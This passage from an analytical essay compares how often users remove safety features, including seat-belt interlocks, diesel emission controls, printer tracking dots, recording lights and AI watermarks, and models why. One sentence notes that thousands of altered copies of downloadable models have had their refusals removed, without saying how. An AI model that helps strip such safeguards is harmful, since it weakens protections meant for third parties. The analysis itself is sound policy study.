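| Currency detection | Central banks and anyone who accepts cash | None, unless copying banknotes | Low | Programs without the detector | Unknown |

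### Why the beneficiary alone is a poor guide

The interlock has the highest of the three removal rates that anyone has measured. Its rate would be the lowest in the table if whom a feature protects determined whether users remove it.

The reason is that the user's gain from removal, which the decision rule in the first section calls g, has two parts:

g = n − b

A user who removes a safety feature gets rid of a nuisance but gives up some protection. If the feature protects third parties, the user loses almost no protection by removing it, and so has almost no personal reason to keep it. But the user has a reason to remove it only if the nuisance is large enough to bother about. For printer tracking dots, the nuisance is also close to zero for almost everyone.

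The interlock's benefit to the driver (b) was large, but drivers felt the nuisance (n) on every trip and needed the benefit only in a crash. Westefeld and Phillips cite an estimate that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 US traffic deaths in 1972. That is about one preventable death a year for every 17,000 Americans, so a driver could go without a belt for years and never regret it. Many drivers presumably gave b less weight than it deserved.

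Who benefits still matters. If the interlock had protected only strangers, b would have been zero and more drivers would probably have unplugged it.

### Noticing the cost

How much users notice a feature's drawbacks fits the table better. Drivers felt the belt, truck owners pay for repairs, and designers can see the logo on a picture. All three features led to widespread removal or successful pressure on the provider. Printer dots, currency detection and invisible marks in pictures have no drawbacks that most users can see, and no comparable wave of removal is known for any of them.

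Later research on seat belts varied the inconvenience to the driver but not who was protected. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested an interlock that lets the engine start but keeps an unbelted driver from putting the car into gear. About 80% of participants found it acceptable, while only 32% favored an ignition interlock, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. The two questions weren't identical, but the answers suggest that letting drivers warm up the engine unbelted removes much of the objection.

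Claude's text watermark fits less well, because some users cancelled their subscriptions over a mark they couldn't see. Users can therefore notice a drawback of an invisible feature once somebody has explained the feature and its possible consequences.

Secrecy reduces this kind of burden, which may partly explain why the printer dots lasted. But it is a poor model for AI companies. Photoshop's detector became public within months of its release and Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard within hours, and in both cases people also objected to the concealment itself. Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, told CBS News that Adobe should have notified its customers prominently. Adobe would have lost little by doing so, because the feature hardly ever affected customers.

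### Ease of removal and switching

Ease of removal matters mainly for people who already want to remove a feature. In the interlock survey, 23% of drivers had a working interlock and said they would like to disable it. Their most common reason for not doing so was that they had never got around to it, and very few mentioned the law. If all of them had disabled it, the removal rate would have been 56% instead of 33%. If the plug had taken an hour to reach, the rate might have been well below 33%.

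When users don't want to remove a safety feature, how easily they could remove it predicts little. Deleting a picture's metadata takes seconds, but most people who make pictures for fun have no reason to do it. Diesel owners, by contrast, have paid thousands of dollars to remove emission controls.

Switching works similarly. Some printers printed no visible dots, but buyers who had never heard of the dots couldn't choose a printer for that reason. Drivers knew about the interlock but couldn't avoid it by buying a different new car, because every new car had one, so they complained to Congress until it ended the mandate. A law that leaves buyers no alternative without the feature can therefore fail if it annoys enough voters.

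Removal seems to be most common when a safety feature has a drawback that many users notice and can easily avoid by removing it. Both conditions hold for refusals in downloadable models, which may be why thousands of altered copies exist. This pattern is plausible, but the table has only three measured rates, which are too few to test it properly.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The interlock rate is a share of drivers in a telephone survey. EPA's diesel figure compares sales of removal products with the number of registered trucks, and Meta's is a share of all glasses sold. Drivers in the survey seem to have been fairly honest, since 51% said they usually wore both belts and observers saw 51% of drivers wearing both, but owners of altered trucks and glasses have more reason to hide what they did.

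The periods differ too. EPA's estimate covers eleven years of sales, and about half of the removals happened by the time a truck was three years old, so perhaps 7% or 8% of trucks lost their controls within three years. The interlock rate was 40% after about a year and a half, so the real difference between the two is probably larger than the gap between 33% and 15%.

The rate can also depend on what counts as removal. The interlock was meant to get people to wear belts. It was disabled or bypassed for 46% of drivers, but 59% of people in the front seats weren't wearing both belts in November 1974. EPA's diesel figure would be higher if it included partial tampering.

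Some removal leaves no evidence, because a page without tracking dots may come from an inkjet, an older laser printer or someone who hid the dots. Counterfeiting statistics also don't show how well currency detection works. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) says counterfeiting remains low overall, but describes the detector as only one of several layers of protection.

The choice of cases also introduces bias, because journalists and prosecutors pay more attention to features that people remove than to those they leave alone. Suppose there are 100 third-party protections and users widely remove ten of them. If the press covers eight of those ten and only nine of the other 90, a reader who hears about these 17 will conclude that users widely remove nearly half of all such protections, when they remove only 10%.

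This comparison includes the interlock and the printer dots because their outcomes are surprising. These two cases can refute the claim that removal depends only on whom a feature protects. But we can't use them to estimate how often that claim leads to wrong predictions, because other features that protect the user may have very low removal rates.

### Average users and harmful users

Let s be the share of users likely to harm someone, H the removal rate among them, and O the rate among everyone else. The average removal rate is

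R = sH + (1 − s)O

When s is small, R depends almost entirely on O. Suppose that one in 1,000 wearers of Meta's glasses wants to film people secretly, that 80% of those wearers disable the light, and that nobody else does. Then R is 0.08%, which is consistent with the figure Meta gave, even though most of the wearers the light was meant to expose have disabled it. If 5% of the harmless wearers also disabled the light because they disliked the blinking, R would rise to about 5%, but the number of people filmed secretly might not change.

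The interlock survey is one of the few studies to measure such a difference, though the people at risk there were mainly the users themselves. Among those who drove 20,000 miles or more a year, and so were the most exposed to crashes, 43% had a disabled interlock, compared with 28% of those who drove less than 10,000 miles.

The effect on the total was modest. If the survey's four mileage groups averaged 7,000, 12,500, 17,500 and 25,000 miles a year, cars with a disabled interlock accounted for 36% of all miles and 33% of drivers. The gap could be far wider for marks on AI pictures.

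The average removal rate is a much better guide to harm for diesel trucks, because every truck without emission controls pollutes the air, whatever its owner intended. It is most misleading for features like the recording light, where a small number of people cause most of the harm.

Harmful users don't always remove a protection, even when they have much to gain. In 2025, collectors examined Pokémon cards that sellers had presented as prototypes from 1995 and 1996, and found printer dots with 2024 dates on many of them. Whoever printed the cards had a strong reason to hide the dots but evidently didn't know about them or didn't bother. H can therefore be well below 100% even for a feature that is easy to defeat, at least until offenders learn about it.

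Researchers could estimate H from confirmed cases of harm. A provider that keeps fingerprints of its AI pictures could take pictures from proven fraud cases, find those that match its database and check whether they still have their watermarks. If 400 of 500 matching pictures had lost the watermark, the removal rate for those pictures would be 80%, whatever the average for all users. The estimate would probably be too low, because edits heavy enough to destroy a watermark can also prevent a match with the fingerprint.
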